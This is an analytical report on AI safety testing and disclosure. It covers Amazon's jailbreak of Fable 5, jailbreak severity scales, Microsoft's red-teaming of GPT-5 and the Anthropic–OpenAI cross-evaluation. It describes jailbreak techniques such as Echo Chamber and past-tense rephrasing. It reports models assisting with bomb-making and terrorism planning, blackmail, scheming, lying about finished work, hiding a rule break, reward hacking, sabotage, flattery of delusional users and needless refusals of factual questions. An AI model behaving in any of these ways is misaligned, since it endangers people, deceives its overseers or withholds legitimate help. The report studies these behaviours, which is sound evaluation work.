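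Whether the demonstration counts as an exploit matters under Anthropic's own rules. In July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should and shouldn't block. It put exploit development among the high-risk uses it expects to block, and wrote that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Yet it had said Amazon's technique gave access only to routine defensive work. If the demonstration counts as an exploit under the July list, the safeguards let through something Anthropic had built them to stop, even if a much weaker model would have supplied the same code. That failure would have done little harm, but it would contradict Anthropic's statement to officials in June, reported by Axios, that the finding did not reveal a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems.

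Anthropic and the letter's signatories judged the bypass by what it got the model to produce, but the administration seems to have been more worried about what the model could do without its safeguards. One official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so on this view any hole in Fable's safeguards was alarming, even if the first results were modest. This may be why the argument that GPT-5.5 could produce the same results did so little to persuade officials.

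Stamos's reassurance has the same weakness. He told Axios that nobody could hand Fable the entire Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and have it find every security bug. He also said that only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully automated attack. But if Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards, Fable's limits hold only as long as those safeguards work.

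The most important question, then, is whether Amazon's technique would have drawn more out of Fable 5 on harder targets. Known and planted flaws suit a test of safeguards because the tester already has the right answers. They are a much weaker test of what the model could find in code that nobody has examined, particularly as the known flaws may have been in its training data. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but it hasn't published a test on harder code. Amazon's results for Mythos itself, which would show how far behind the jailbroken Fable 5 was, are also private.

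### What it would take to repeat the test

Someone with no stake could settle much of this by replication, which means repeating a test from its description to see whether the result holds. But most of the information they would need is still private.

| What a replicator needs | What is public |
|---|---|
| Model version | Partly. Amazon attacked Fable 5 within days of its June 9 release. Anthropic has since changed the safeguards. |
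| Prompts | Partly. The press has quoted a fragment, but nobody has published the full sequence. |
| Code under test | Partly. It was a mix of known and planted flaws, but no list of the programs is public. |
| Human help | Partly. Moussouris mentions manual steps, but not how many or how skilled. |
| Number of attempts | No. |
| Success rate | No. |
| Scoring rule | No. |
| Comparison models | Partly. Moussouris names Amazon's other models but gives no results. Anthropic names eight of its own comparison models but gives no success rates. |

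Even the full report wouldn't let outsiders replicate Amazon's findings on their own. Anthropic replaced the classifier before it restored Fable 5, so customers can't use the version that Amazon attacked. Anthropic would need to run the old safeguards again, which should be possible, since it says CAISI has tested both the old and new ones.

A tester can disclose far more than Amazon did without publishing a working attack. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI attacked Fable 5 and three competing models, using combinations of more than 60 publicly documented techniques. FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if the attack succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of five risk areas. It found 448 universal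 jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

If 0.3% of FAR.AI's random attacks worked on Fable 5, a run of 1,000 would still produce no successes about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Given FAR.AI's clean result, the true share is therefore probably below 0.3%, at least for attacks of this type. FAR.AI's test can't confirm or refute Amazon's, because it came after the repair and looked for attacks that get the model to answer dangerous requests across a whole field. But it shows that the public can learn a lot from a page of figures, and Amazon hasn't released any.

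### How severe was the jailbreak?

In June, the industry had no agreed way to grade a jailbreak. Anthropic's July post included an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, on which it had been working with partners from Project Glasswing. It has four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
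- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A finding that scores zero for capability gain is automatically level 0. The scorer can raise the final level, for example because there is no quick fix, but can't lower it.

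The closest thing to a later version of Anthropic's draft is the Jailbreak Rating Framework from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum has released version 1.0, is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime. The framework uses much the same four criteria as Anthropic's draft, each scored from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware found the two strikingly similar but couldn't confirm that Anthropic had helped to write the Forum's framework.

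Amazon's finding scores zero on capability gain if Anthropic's comparison is right, because an attacker could have got the same results from several other models. If Amazon had reached the dangerous parts of Mythos, as Axios's sources said, the score would be near the top. The Forum gives a 3 when a jailbroken model performs about as well as one without safeguards. Capability gain limits the overall rating in both schemes, so that rating depends mostly on a comparison that only Anthropic has described.

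The score for breadth is probably low to middling. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5 e Fable 5*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's researchers found vulnerabilities in at least four pieces of software. That rules out a zero on Anthropic's draft, which gives zero only to techniques that work on a single vulnerability. But the Forum's top score requires at least two unrelated kinds of attack, and the public accounts describe only finding flaws and demonstrating one of those flaws.

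The evidence on ease of weaponization is contradictory. Moussouris's multistep manual process would earn a low score, but Anthropic told officials that the jailbreak was relatively simple, according to Axios, which would raise the score. Both were trying to reassure people, Moussouris by stressing how much the humans had done and Anthropic by stressing how simple the jailbreak was.

The discoverability criterion is awkward for the finding's critics. The draft gives a zero to a technique that takes months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, and the top score to one easy enough to find that it might as well be public. Amazon kept the details from the public, which points to a low score. But Moussouris's defence was that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. The more ordinary the questions, the more people would have found the same result,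 which points to a higher score. After the press quoted some of the wording, a low score was hard to justify.

On Anthropic's figures, then, the finding rates a zero. Without them, the public facts are compatible with almost any grade.

The companies drafting these scales have a stake in how findings are graded. Anthropic wrote its draft just after losing a product over a finding that the draft would rate as harmless. Amazon, which reported that finding, joined the work, as did Microsoft and Google, which sell their own models. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, but not Amazon, founded the Frontier Model Forum with OpenAI. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* accepts Anthropic's view that the jailbreak was minor, though it says it knows very little about the details. But it also describes the company as bidding to write rules for the whole industry.

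The central criterion is still reasonable, because nobody needs to jailbreak Fable 5 to get something that Kimi readily provides. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find it then would have been severe, but the same result today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

The comparison includes other AI models, so jailbreaks of a developer's model look less serious when its competitors have poor safeguards. If attackers could get the same dangerous help from every leading model, each company could truthfully report that the jailbreak of its own model added nothing. Anthropic also proposes to use the scale to decide how it responds to jailbreaks, so it would be rating the severity of its own product's failures.

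### What secrecy protects

Amazon hasn't publicly made a case for keeping the report private, but there is a respectable one.

Other people can reuse a published attack, including on models its discoverer never tested. FAR.AI needed only publicly documented techniques to break two of the four models it attacked. Finding a working universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search cost over $14,200 per model on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and found none. A software company can usually repair a published flaw in its own program, but a jailbreak may also work on models whose developers are slow to respond or give the problem little priority. Developers who study published attacks can also learn from them.

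Publication can also spoil a test. A developer can train its model to refuse the published prompts and close variants, which improves the score without making the model much harder to attack in other ways. This is a good reason to keep some test prompts private, but it hardly applies to Amazon's report and Fable 5, because Anthropic already has the report and has trained a classifier to block the technique in it. Keeping the report private might at most preserve the prompts as a fresh test for other companies' models.

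Neither argument justifies withholding the whole report. The vulnerabilities in the open-source code were already public, and the planted ones don't exist in any real product. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the number of attempts, the success rate or the scoring rule. The case for withholding the prompts is the strongest, but it has weakened since Anthropic fixed the flaw.

Secrecy also hurts people who use the model. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complained that the new safeguards were sending routine coding and debugging work to a weaker model. Defenders haven't seen the finding that prompted the repair, so they can't tell whether it was serious enough to justify a few extra refusals or so trivial that no repair was needed.

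### Publishing part of the report

Security researchers commonly give a product's maker about 90 days before they publish the details of a flaw. If Amazon had done this, it could have published in September, more than two months after Anthropic restored Fable 5 with the new classifier. Delay works less well for jailbreaks that also affect other models, since those models may never all be safe at the same time. The delay also needs a fixed end date, because otherwise a tester with a financial reason to keep quiet can keep waiting.

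A summary with success rates could come out much sooner. Amazon could state how many programs it tested, how often Fable 5 complied and how the other models did on the same tasks, without publishing any prompts. Readers would still have to trust Amazon's counts, but other testers could check specific numbers against their own results, which they can't do with descriptions like "minor" or "national security threat".

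Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, takes this approach and has ties of its own. In December, Gray Swan (2026) launched a public Frontier Hazard Tracker with 17 benchmarks and results that anyone can examine and cite. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring instead of doing the task. Five models from Anthropic and OpenAI did so between 0.7% and 9.5% of the time. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It also carries out private evaluations for AI laboratories and developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, whose chips those laboratories buy. Outsiders can check the tracker's figures, although these ties remain.

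The best remedy would be to give a second tester the complete report, the test code and access to the old safeguards. That tester could keep the prompts secret and publish only its success rates and verdict. Only Anthropic is known to have had all three. Moussouris had the paper, and CAISI had the safeguards and may have had more.

Some of the new arrangements make jailbreaks easier to report but no easier to verify in public. Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 for its review. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that developers must provide effective channels for such reports, and one of its authors does jailbreak research. These channels help developers fix flaws, but the developer still receives and judges the evidence. Anthropic has also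 promised government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and computing power for their work. What any outside tester may publish depends largely on its contract.

Governments have their own reasons to keep results quiet, even though they seem like obvious second testers because they have no product to sell. In August 2025, Will Knight reported in Wired that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, had completed a red-teaming study and never published it. For the study, a few dozen researchers spent two days at a security conference in October 2024 attacking AI systems and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave. They also exposed shortcomings in NIST's guidance for testing AI systems. Anonymous sources told Wired that NIST had held back this and several other AI documents for fear of clashing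 with the incoming Trump administration.

The sources could be wrong about the reason, and an agency may also be slow to publish a study that criticises its own guidance. Either way, the public did not get the results of a completed test, and no investor or cloud host was to blame. The same worry applies to CAISI's work on Fable 5. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised questions about the real reason for the controls. If CAISI had found that Amazon's jailbreak was trivial, publishing the details would have embarrassed its own department. Committing before the test began to publish the main figures by a set date would have made it harder to withhold an unwelcome result.

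## Microsoft's red team and OpenAI's models

Unlike Amazon with Fable 5, Microsoft has published the conclusion of a security test on a partner's model. In August 2025, it announced that its AI Red Team had attacked GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, before its release and reached a favourable verdict. Microsoft began selling the model and building it into its own products the same day. Its announcements contain very little detail about how the team came to that verdict.

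### Microsoft's financial interest in OpenAI

Microsoft owned around 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025 and about 24% in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* values the 27% stake at roughly $135 billion.

Microsoft's financial interest in OpenAI goes beyond its shares. In the quarter ending September 30, Microsoft took in $10 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI, almost 11% of its total sales. That is nearly three quarters of the roughly $13.8 billion it had invested in OpenAI since 2019, although revenue isn't profit. Microsoft didn't say how much of the $10 billion came from cloud services and how much from its share of OpenAI's sales. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September,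 so Microsoft has an interest in OpenAI's financial health as a creditor as well as a shareholder.

In October 2025 OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud division. A revised agreement in April 2026 allowed OpenAI to sell its models through any cloud. Azure remains OpenAI's main cloud partner and gets OpenAI's products first, according to *Microsoft Aktie* (2026), an article for German investors.

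OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, though neither company has confirmed the percentage. The payments run until 2030 and, according to HotHardware, are capped at $38 billion. At 20%, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion in revenue, and Microsoft would then earn nothing more from this arrangement.

Microsoft also competes with OpenAI. At its Build conference in 2026 it unveiled seven of its own models, including MAI-Thinking-1, its first reasoning model (one that works through a problem before it answers). A Microsoft coding model is already reaching users of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that also runs on OpenAI's models. Some customers who lost faith in OpenAI might switch to a Microsoft model, but Microsoft would have to sell a lot of its own AI to replace $10 billion a quarter. It still has more to gain financially from OpenAI's success than from its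 failure. The difference was probably greater when Microsoft's red team tested GPT-5, because Microsoft then had exclusive cloud rights and no reasoning model of its own to sell.

### Three versions of the verdict on GPT-5

Microsoft opened its GPT-5 launch announcement with a banner reading "Microsoft loves GPT-5". In the same announcement, it reported that its AI Red Team had tested the GPT-5 reasoning model and found "one of the strongest AI safety profiles among prior OpenAI models". It named two kinds of attack, malware generation and automated fraud, and referred to the rest only as "other harms".

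In Microsoft's *GPT-5 in Azure AI Foundry*, Sarah Bird, the company's chief product officer for responsible AI, said GPT-5 performed as well as o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, or better. *Positive progress*, a later Microsoft post for start-ups, called GPT-5 "qualitatively safer" than o3, especially in content safety and in "frontier" safety, which concerns the dangers of the most advanced capabilities. It also said that GPT-5 resists jailbreaks and refuses to write weaponizable code.

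The claim became stronger in the start-up post, which rules out the tie with o3 that Bird's wording allows. "Qualitatively" may mean that the testers formed an overall impression instead of comparing success rates, but the post doesn't explain the word.

All three posts compare GPT-5 only with OpenAI's other models. Microsoft was selling those too, so it could rank GPT-5 above o3 without putting any revenue at risk. The comparison doesn't help a customer choosing between GPT-5 and a model from Anthropic or Google.

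The verdict also covers fewer products than a reader might assume. According to the launch announcement, the red team tested the reasoning model. The Azure post introduces four versions of GPT-5, including a small, fast one called nano and another built for chat, but quotes Bird on "GPT-5" in general. A small model can have different weaknesses from a large one, so a customer who picks nano has no verdict to rely on. Azure also runs its own filters on every prompt and answer. The post seems to describe the model without these filters, but it doesn't say whether they were on when the team attacked it.

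Naming two kinds of attack on which a new model does better is weak evidence that it is safer, unless the full list is also given. Suppose the new model is exactly as safe as the old one, testers try ten kinds of attack, and luck alone decides which model does better on each. The new model would still do better on at least two about 99% of the time (1 − 11/1024 ≈ 0.99), and its maker could truthfully advertise those two. There is no sign that Microsoft picked its examples this way, but scores for every category tested would rule it out.

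The posts also leave out how many people attacked the model, for how long and how many times. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025), reports more than 9,000 hours of work by over 400 external testers and experts. That averages about 22 hours each. The total covers all the red-teaming campaigns, so it doesn't show how much of the work was Microsoft's.

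None of the three posts describes an attack that worked, which is perhaps their oddest omission. A serious red team nearly always gets something past a model if it tries often enough. Microsoft's team may well have found flaws that OpenAI fixed before the launch, in which case the posts leave out the most useful results of the test. But a customer who reads only that the model did well can't tell how hard the test was.

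None of the posts mentions that Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, either. The launch announcement does say that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on Azure, and Microsoft is clearly selling the model. Many business customers would have known about the investment anyway, but Microsoft could have disclosed it next to the verdict in one sentence.

### Outside testers disagreed within days

SPLX, which sells AI red-teaming, ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against GPT-5 in the days after its release. The default version scored 2.4% for security and 13.6% for safety. Ante Gojsalic, SPLX's co-founder, told CyberScoop that the result was "terrible" and that GPT-5 was no better than some open-source models. He thought OpenAI and Microsoft had probably run a narrow set of tests with little relevance to industry.

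The two tests measured different things, so SPLX's low scores don't directly contradict Microsoft's verdict. SPLX's lowest score, 1.7%, was for "business alignment", which includes turning down tasks outside the model's assigned domain and not promoting a competitor's products. A general-purpose model has no assigned domain by default, and it could fail most of the business alignment test and still refuse to write malware. SPLX's scores improved significantly once the testers gave GPT-5 better instructions, as a business normally would. SPLX also has a commercial reason to alarm companies about the models they use.

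Another security firm, NeuralTrust, reported a jailbreak in the same week. Its technique, Echo Chamber, uses a series of requests, none openly malicious, to gradually lead the model away from its safeguards. The jailbreak makes the start-up post's unqualified statement that GPT-5 resists jailbreaks hard to defend, though it doesn't refute the claim that GPT-5 was among OpenAI's safest models, since the others may have been easier to break. Microsoft published the post after the first wave of feedback on GPT-5 had subsided, so NeuralTrust's result was probably already public.

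The most direct challenge to Microsoft's comparison is CyberScoop's report that researchers had found weaknesses in GPT-5 that OpenAI had already fixed in older models. The article doesn't name the older models, but if o3 was one of them, GPT-5 was worse than o3 in at least some respects.

An OpenAI spokesperson responded to SPLX's criticism by saying the company had tested GPT-5 with StrongReject, an academic jailbreak benchmark. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company later replaced its StrongReject-based test with a harder one, in which the attacker adapts and escalates over several turns. NeuralTrust's attack had also worked over several turns. The change gives some support to critics who thought the 2025 tests were too easy, but it concerns OpenAI's own benchmark, and Microsoft's posts don't identify the attacks its team used.

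### What OpenAI and Microsoft published in 2026

The GPT-5.5 card, from April 2026, shows how much a developer can publish about an outside test. It summarises work on dangerous capabilities and deception by five outside organisations, none of them Microsoft: CAISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, the security company Irregular, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their users.

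The British institute tested whether GPT-5.5 could break into a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. The model succeeded in one of ten attempts. The card gives the computing limit for each attempt, says that a higher limit would have improved the results, and warns that the simulation had no active defenders. SecureBio gave the dates of its test and said that the versions it saw differed slightly from the released one. It had not systematically checked whether jailbreaks could get around the safeguards. Readers can challenge findings like these because the number of attempts and the gaps in testing are disclosed.

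Apollo gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, and the model lied about having finished it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.4. A tester's unfavorable findings can therefore appear in the developer's own document, although OpenAI decides what goes into the card. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company also approves what outside assessors publish themselves. Microsoft isn't among the assessors named there, and it is unclear whether similar terms bind it.

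Microsoft has said less about its red team's findings in its recent launch posts. When it offered GPT-5.6 to customers in July 2026, it listed many features and prices but gave no verdict from its red team. When GPT-6 Astra began rolling out in September, Microsoft relayed OpenAI's description of Astra as its most aligned model to date and again gave no finding of its own.

The red team may still test every OpenAI model and report privately. Microsoft may have decided that publishing a verdict doesn't help sell software, or the new agreement with OpenAI may have changed who tests what. The team may also have had less to praise. Microsoft never promised to publish a verdict on each model, so its silence about Astra is poor evidence of a bad result. But if it publishes only favorable verdicts, customers will have to guess at the other results.

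### Testing for its own customers

The strongest argument against this suspicion is that Microsoft uses the models itself. On the day GPT-5 was released, Microsoft added it to Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can read a company's emails and documents, and to GitHub Copilot, which helps write a company's software. Because its own main products depended on the model, Microsoft had a stronger reason than a cloud host usually has to find flaws before its customers did.

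Some evidence suggests that Microsoft acts on bad results. TechStory reported that early findings about Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, revealed serious problems. Microsoft then planned to offer the model on Azure only to selected business customers in a private preview.

That counts in Microsoft's favour, but it is a weak test of the conflict of interest. Microsoft had far less at stake in Grok than in OpenAI's models. Grok was also in the news for generating sexually explicit images of the singer Taylor Swift without her consent, so caution was the easier commercial choice. Restricting GPT-5 would have held back a model that Microsoft was about to put into its main products.

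Microsoft can also protect its customers from a weakness without publishing it, by adding a filter on Azure. Since April 2026, others have been able to buy the same model through a different cloud, where Azure's filters don't protect them. The Astra post says that even on Azure, the protections don't eliminate risk and each organisation remains responsible for choosing suitable controls.

### The joint safety board

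Microsoft and OpenAI also had a formal arrangement for deciding whether a model was ready. In its response to the British government before the AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described a joint Deployment Safety Board whose processes dated from 2021. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one had to go through a review before its first release or its use in another product. The review included examining what the model could do. Microsoft said several advanced models, including GPT-4, had gone through this process.

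Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India in 2022, without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in The New Yorker. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* relays their account, which drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents.

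The two accounts can both be true, since the board may have reviewed GPT-4 for its main release after the Indian test. But a reader of Microsoft's 2023 description would not have learned that the company had gone ahead with that test without the board. If the report is right, it weakens the argument that having its own customers makes a host careful, because the people using Bing in India were Microsoft's customers, yet it was OpenAI that urged caution.

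Even if both companies had followed the rules, the board would not have been an independent check, because both stood to profit from a release. It could still have been useful if either company could use it to stop the other, but OpenAI apparently couldn't do so in India. Microsoft's launch posts for GPT-5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra don't mention the board, so customers can't tell from them whether it reviewed any of these models or still meets.

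## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Microsoft compared GPT-5 only with other OpenAI models, which it also sold. That same summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, a comparison that could have lost them customers. Both published their results on August 27, 2025, including those in which the rival did better. A competitor may have reasons to exaggerate a rival's faults, but each company knew that the other was writing a report too.

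### What each company tested

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both teams ran the same tests on their own company's models for comparison. All six models were already on sale, and the testers used them through an API, which lets software send requests to a model.

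Each company loosened some of the filters around its models so that they wouldn't interrupt the other's tests. The safeguards trained into the models stayed in place. The tests therefore covered the models with less protection than most customers get, and ChatGPT has further instructions and filters that the API lacks.

Each company chose tests it already used internally. Anthropic also chose which OpenAI models to test. It left out o3-pro, the flagship reasoning model, because Anthropic's tools didn't work well with the API that o3-pro required. OpenAI's tests for deception came from a partnership with Apollo Research. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo also helped arrange the exercise.

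The companies exchanged results before publication. Bowman and colleagues say this was to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings about how each side had used the other's models. They don't say what, if anything, changed after the exchange.

### What the tests found

OpenAI asked factual questions with web search switched off, and the Claude models refused as many as 70% of them. OpenAI's o3 refused far fewer. On questions about real people, it gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more invented ones. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models, so Claude's extra refusals didn't make its remaining answers more reliable. Sonnet 4 refused 81% of the music and entertainment questions and got only a quarter of the rest right, so it correctly answered about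 5 in every 100. OpenAI says these questions are almost trivial for models with web search on.

The Claude models did better than OpenAI's when instructions conflicted. In one test, OpenAI hid a password in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, and tried to trick the model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores. In longer conversations, where a user kept pushing the model to break its instructions, the Claude models slightly outperformed o3 and beat OpenAI's other models by more.

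To test resistance to jailbreaks, OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways. The reasoning models from both companies resisted most of these attempts. The very simple trick of asking how people *used to* do the forbidden thing worked best against Claude. An automatic grader scored Claude below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the errors and concluded that most of the gap came from the grader. In one case, a landlord asked how to disguise his discrimination against tenants. Opus 4 replied with lawful screening criteria, which the grader marked as a successful jailbreak.

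Anthropic's most alarming results concerned misuse. An AI agent based on Claude played the user in over 1,000 long conversations and often gave the target model a system prompt that encouraged it to comply. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with planning terrorist attacks, making bombs and shopping for nuclear materials on the dark web. In most cases a direct request was enough. Opus 4 did many of the same things, but it often cooperated less fully and needed a more elaborate pretext. Sonnet 4 and o3 were more cautious, but o3 scored high for needless refusals in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

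Bowman and colleagues found that every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, or flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. The most serious form, encouraging a user who seemed delusional, was especially common in GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's own Opus 4. A model would typically suggest at first that the user seek help, then start encouraging the delusion after the user had ignored the suggestion for a few turns. Even o3 went along with a simulated cancer patient who believed that an oncologist was poisoning them. Anthropic plotted average scores for this behaviour but warned that the absolute values mean little because they depend on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts.

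Both companies also tested for deception and self-preservation. In Anthropic's fictional scenarios, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to modify the scenarios for these two models, so the rates aren't comparable with those for the others. OpenAI ran 13 scenarios 100 times each and found almost no difference between the two companies' models. Average rates of scheming were below 25% for all of them, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*

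These findings are now mainly of historical interest. By the time the reports appeared, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had moved on to Opus 4.1. By December 2026, the companies' models included GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. The 2025 results don't help anyone choose between these newer models, but the design of the exercise is still worth studying because the two companies have discussed repeating it.

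### What reciprocity does to a report

A competitor's praise is usually more credible than its criticism. Anthropic had no commercial reason to write that o3 often matched or outperformed its own best public models, and OpenAI had none to rank Claude first at handling conflicting instructions.

Criticism needs more checking, and here the criticised company could respond. OpenAI didn't dispute the misuse findings. It wrote that Anthropic had identified several areas with room for improvement, which generally matched OpenAI's own research priorities. This is good evidence that the problems were real, because OpenAI would have gained from denying them. OpenAI also said that GPT-5 was significantly better, and Anthropic reported that Opus 4.1 had improved significantly on misuse and moderately on sycophancy. Each company therefore used its report partly to promote a newer model that the other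 hadn't tested in the exercise.

Companies that test each other's models can also be too gentle. Suppose a company gains 1 point by publishing its worst findings about a rival, and the rival loses 2. Each ends up with −1 if both publish and 0 if both hold back. In a single round with no chance to respond, each does better by publishing, whatever the other does. But if each sees the other's results before publishing, or expects another round, it can threaten to answer a harsh report with one of its own, and both may prefer to hold back.

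There is no direct evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to spare each other, and if they had, they would hardly have left in the bomb recipes. But the summary of Anthropic's report describes o3 and o4-mini as aligned as well as Anthropic's own models or better overall, while Bowman and colleagues write further down that o4-mini was worse on many measures, including cooperation with misuse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI-Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic as saying that o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 "often looked somewhat more concerning than either Claude model". The summary may give weight to other tests, such as the blackmail scenarios, where o4-mini did well. Still, anyone who read only the summary would get a more favorable impression of o4-mini than the main test supports.

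The two companies also share an interest in the industry's reputation, since both would like governments and customers to believe that AI developers can check each other's work. Anthropic concluded that no model from either company was "egregiously misaligned", and OpenAI hoped the exercise would show a valuable way to evaluate safety across the industry. Anthropic's conclusion may well be correct, but neither company had much to gain from a more worrying one. If their models shared a serious fault, neither company could embarrass the other without drawing attention to its own product. The right of reply doesn't protect against this, because both companies would rather say nothing.

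### Tests built on the tester's own models

A company's own tests can easily put its own models at a disadvantage. OpenAI's red-teamers found many of the conversations in the conflicting-instructions test by attacking particular OpenAI models, and the company then replayed them word for word against Claude.

Suppose two models each fail against 5% of all possible attacks, and their weaknesses are unrelated. If a red team collects 100 attacks that work on its own model and tries them on the rival's, its own model will fail against all 100 and the rival's against about five, although the two are equally safe. OpenAI's test was less extreme because the red-teamers had worked on various models and versions, but the company acknowledged that Claude's strong result was to be expected given how the attacks were collected. OpenAI's praise for Claude on this test may therefore overstate how well Claude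 resisted attacks, even if the praise was sincere.

The deception tests have the same problem. OpenAI developed almost all of its scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models, yet Claude did no better than OpenAI's models overall. Claude might have done worse than them if the scenarios had been designed around its weaknesses. Anthropic's blackmail scenarios had the opposite bias because its researchers designed them with Claude's known problems in mind.

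The software around a model more often favours the tester's own model. To let OpenAI's models use tools, Anthropic used a text-based set-up it had built and optimised for Claude, instead of OpenAI's dedicated system. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of all conversations. Bowman and colleagues thought this had little effect on the results for misuse and sycophancy but complicated those for deception. They published no deception scores from their main test, in part because the AI agent running it often failed to set up the scenarios properly.

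Sometimes a handicap makes a model look safer. In SHADE-Arena, another Anthropic test, a model has to finish an ordinary task while secretly carrying out a harmful one. The Claude models were much better at this sabotage than OpenAI's. But the test discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns, which may have hurt o3 and o4-mini most. Anthropic attributed most of the gap to how capable the models were under these conditions. OpenAI's low sabotage scores are therefore weak evidence that its models would be bad at sabotage in normal use.

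The two companies also had different access to each other's models. OpenAI could read Claude's reasoning, and it published passages in which Opus 4 planned to avoid admitting that it had broken a rule. Anthropic couldn't use tests that required access to a model's private reasoning. It also switched Claude's reasoning mode off for its main test, while OpenAI generally left it on. The two reports therefore often describe Opus 4 in different modes, which matters because OpenAI found that it schemed more with reasoning on.

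OpenAI made at least one choice that lowered its own scores. Its API lets a business send a "developer message", an extra layer of instructions that Claude's API didn't have. With that message, o3 scored over 0.98 on a test in which the model plays a maths tutor and must not give away the answer. OpenAI left the message out to make the main comparison more direct.

Scoring is harder to assess because a Claude model generated many of Anthropic's test conversations and another scored them. The judge didn't see which model it was scoring, except in rare cases where the model named itself, but it might still have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own. Anthropic's researchers also reviewed results manually. The ranking depended on which Claude-based agent they used for testing. o3 no longer did better than the Claude 4 models when a different agent ran 50 investigations of each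 model, relying on many short conversations.

Both companies warned readers about these limitations. OpenAI wrote that the exercise didn't support sweeping claims, and Anthropic put broad impressions ahead of precise comparisons. The numbers are most useful for showing that a model can do something bad, and much less reliable for deciding which company's models are safer.

### Anthropic withdraws OpenAI's access

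Anthropic finished its tests in early July. On August 1, almost four weeks before the reports came out, it announced that it had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, ahead of the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product, train a competing model without approval, or reverse-engineer the service.

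OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard in the industry, to measure progress and improve safety. According to Wired, as relayed in The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing, and responses to prompts about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation.

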